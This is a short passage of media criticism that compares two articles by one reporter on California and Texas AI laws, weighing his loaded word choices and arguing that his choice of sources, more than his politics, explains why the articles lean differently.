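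A few of his own words are not quite neutral. He called California's two laws "landmark" bills, and he wrote that states might regulate AI in a "fragmented manner", which is how people who want a single federal law usually describe the problem. But he also drew attention to the missing kill switch, as Newsom's critics did. The Texas article includes no one who thought the law too weak, while no one in the September article thought the proposals too strong. If he had a settled view, the two articles would probably lean the same way, so his choice of sources explains the difference better than his politics do.
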